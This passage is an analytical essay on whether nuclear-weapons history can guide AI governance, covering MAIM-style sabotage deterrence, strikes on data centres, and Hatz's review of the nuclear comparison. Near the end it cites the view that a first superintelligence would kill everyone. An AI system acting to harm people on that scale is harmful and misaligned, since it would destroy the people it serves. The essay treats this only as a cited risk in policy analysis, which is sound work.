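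In March 2026, Iran showed that data centres are easy to hit. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that drones or missiles struck three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf and disrupted banking and payments. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* adds that Amazon confirmed direct hits on two, while a nearby explosion damaged the third. But Iran attacked ordinary cloud services near its own territory during a war, whereas stopping AI development in the United States or China by force would mean attacking a nuclear power on its own soil.

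In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND Corporation researcher Mazarr thinks that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers could wait in a crisis because each could still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a country that waits too long loses its chance to act, so both sides would watch each other nervously and might attack over a misunderstanding.

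Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers, since frightened governments would think of sabotage even without MAIM. Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS offers some evidence for this. It advises American officials to rehearse when and how they might step in to keep China from building AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* makes this sound like a recommendation to attack, although it quotes Stokes calling missile strikes the most dangerous option.

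Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM also works only if the important decision-makers in both governments share its basic assumptions, including the belief that the AI is dangerous. A government that regards its AI project as ordinary business would see sabotage as plain aggression. They also expect MAIM to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would make dangerous projects easier to carry out.

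MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the building of very large data centres. A rival could see these more easily and would have more time to react. But the threat would hold back many useful AI systems along with the dangerous ones, so governments would accept it only if they were far more worried than they are now.

Others would rather prepare for dangerous AI than threaten its builders. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress and make their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, and explicitly does not try to slow AI down. These strategies might prevent a war over AI, but they would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system.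 Hiding and dispersing AI facilities, as Mazarr advises, would also make them harder to inspect.

### What critics of the comparison say

Many critics think AI and nuclear weapons are too different for one to teach us much about the other. To see how researchers have used the comparison, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and followed up their references. She selected 43 works that focused on AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded works that hardly discussed a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for applying existing law to particular uses of AI. The selected works address four kinds of problem.

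| Problem | A lesson that some of the researchers draw |
|---|---|
| The early development of a powerful technology | Secrets leak even from well-guarded projects, so safety work should not wait until just before the system is ready |
| International security | Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can backfire if it encourages them to deploy immature systems sooner |
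| International institutions and agreements | An IAEA for AI would find software harder to monitor than uranium, and the IAEA itself has struggled to enforce its rules |
| Safety rules within a country | Developers should have to show that the risk is below a limit set in advance |

The most common objection to the comparison is that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the computer. Makrehchi agrees that AI's risks resemble those of nuclear technology, but compares its effects on work to those of the Industrial Revolution. Other critics say that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private organisations do much of the research, that experts disagree about the risks, and that AI changes too fast for negotiations to keep up.

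The objection that AI is general-purpose has force against any plan to decline dangerous AI. A country can refuse nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power, because most reactors run on uranium far less enriched than a bomb's. AI has no equally clear line between dangerous and useful systems. Companies improve their models in broad ways, as MIRI notes, so a model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Giving up the dangerous system may therefore also mean giving up a good deal of medicine, science and profit, which makes restraint harder but doesn't reduce the danger.

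Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ greatly but argues that comparing them is still useful. Researchers can use well-developed ideas about deterrence and stability from nuclear history to describe exactly how AI is different. They can also learn from plans that failed, such as the Baruch Plan. Powerful governments once seriously discussed giving up a weapon to an international authority, so similar proposals for AI are not absurd. If a nuclear policy would not work for AI, finding out why is also useful.

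This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to use it to make predictions. Hatz looked only at works that already used the nuclear comparison, so her review can't show that this comparison is more informative than one with aviation or medicine. She also notes that some of the historians she reviewed warn that there is only one nuclear history, which can't be rerun. Nobody can find out, for example, what would have happened if Joliot-Curie had kept his results secret.

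### What nuclear history can support

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many others could have made them, so not everyone who can build a dangerous technology will build it. But understanding the danger is not always enough to keep a technology from being built. The US government built the hydrogen bomb against the advice of Oppenheimer and his colleagues, who understood it very well.

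The comparison with nuclear weapons is no basis for estimating how likely AI companies are to refrain from building dangerous AI. Inspections, alliances, threats and the difficulty of producing fissile material all helped to keep countries from building nuclear weapons. AI companies face few such obstacles, and the makers of open-weight models have recently been only months behind the leading companies.

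Most of the successes also came late. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect 25 years after the first explosion, and the test bans, warhead limits and South African disarmament all dealt with weapons that already existed. If dangerous AI first appears as a series of limited accidents, governments might likewise bring it under control after some damage. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first superintelligence would kill everyone, people would have to stop before anyone had built one. Scientists tried to prevent the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb from being built, and failed.
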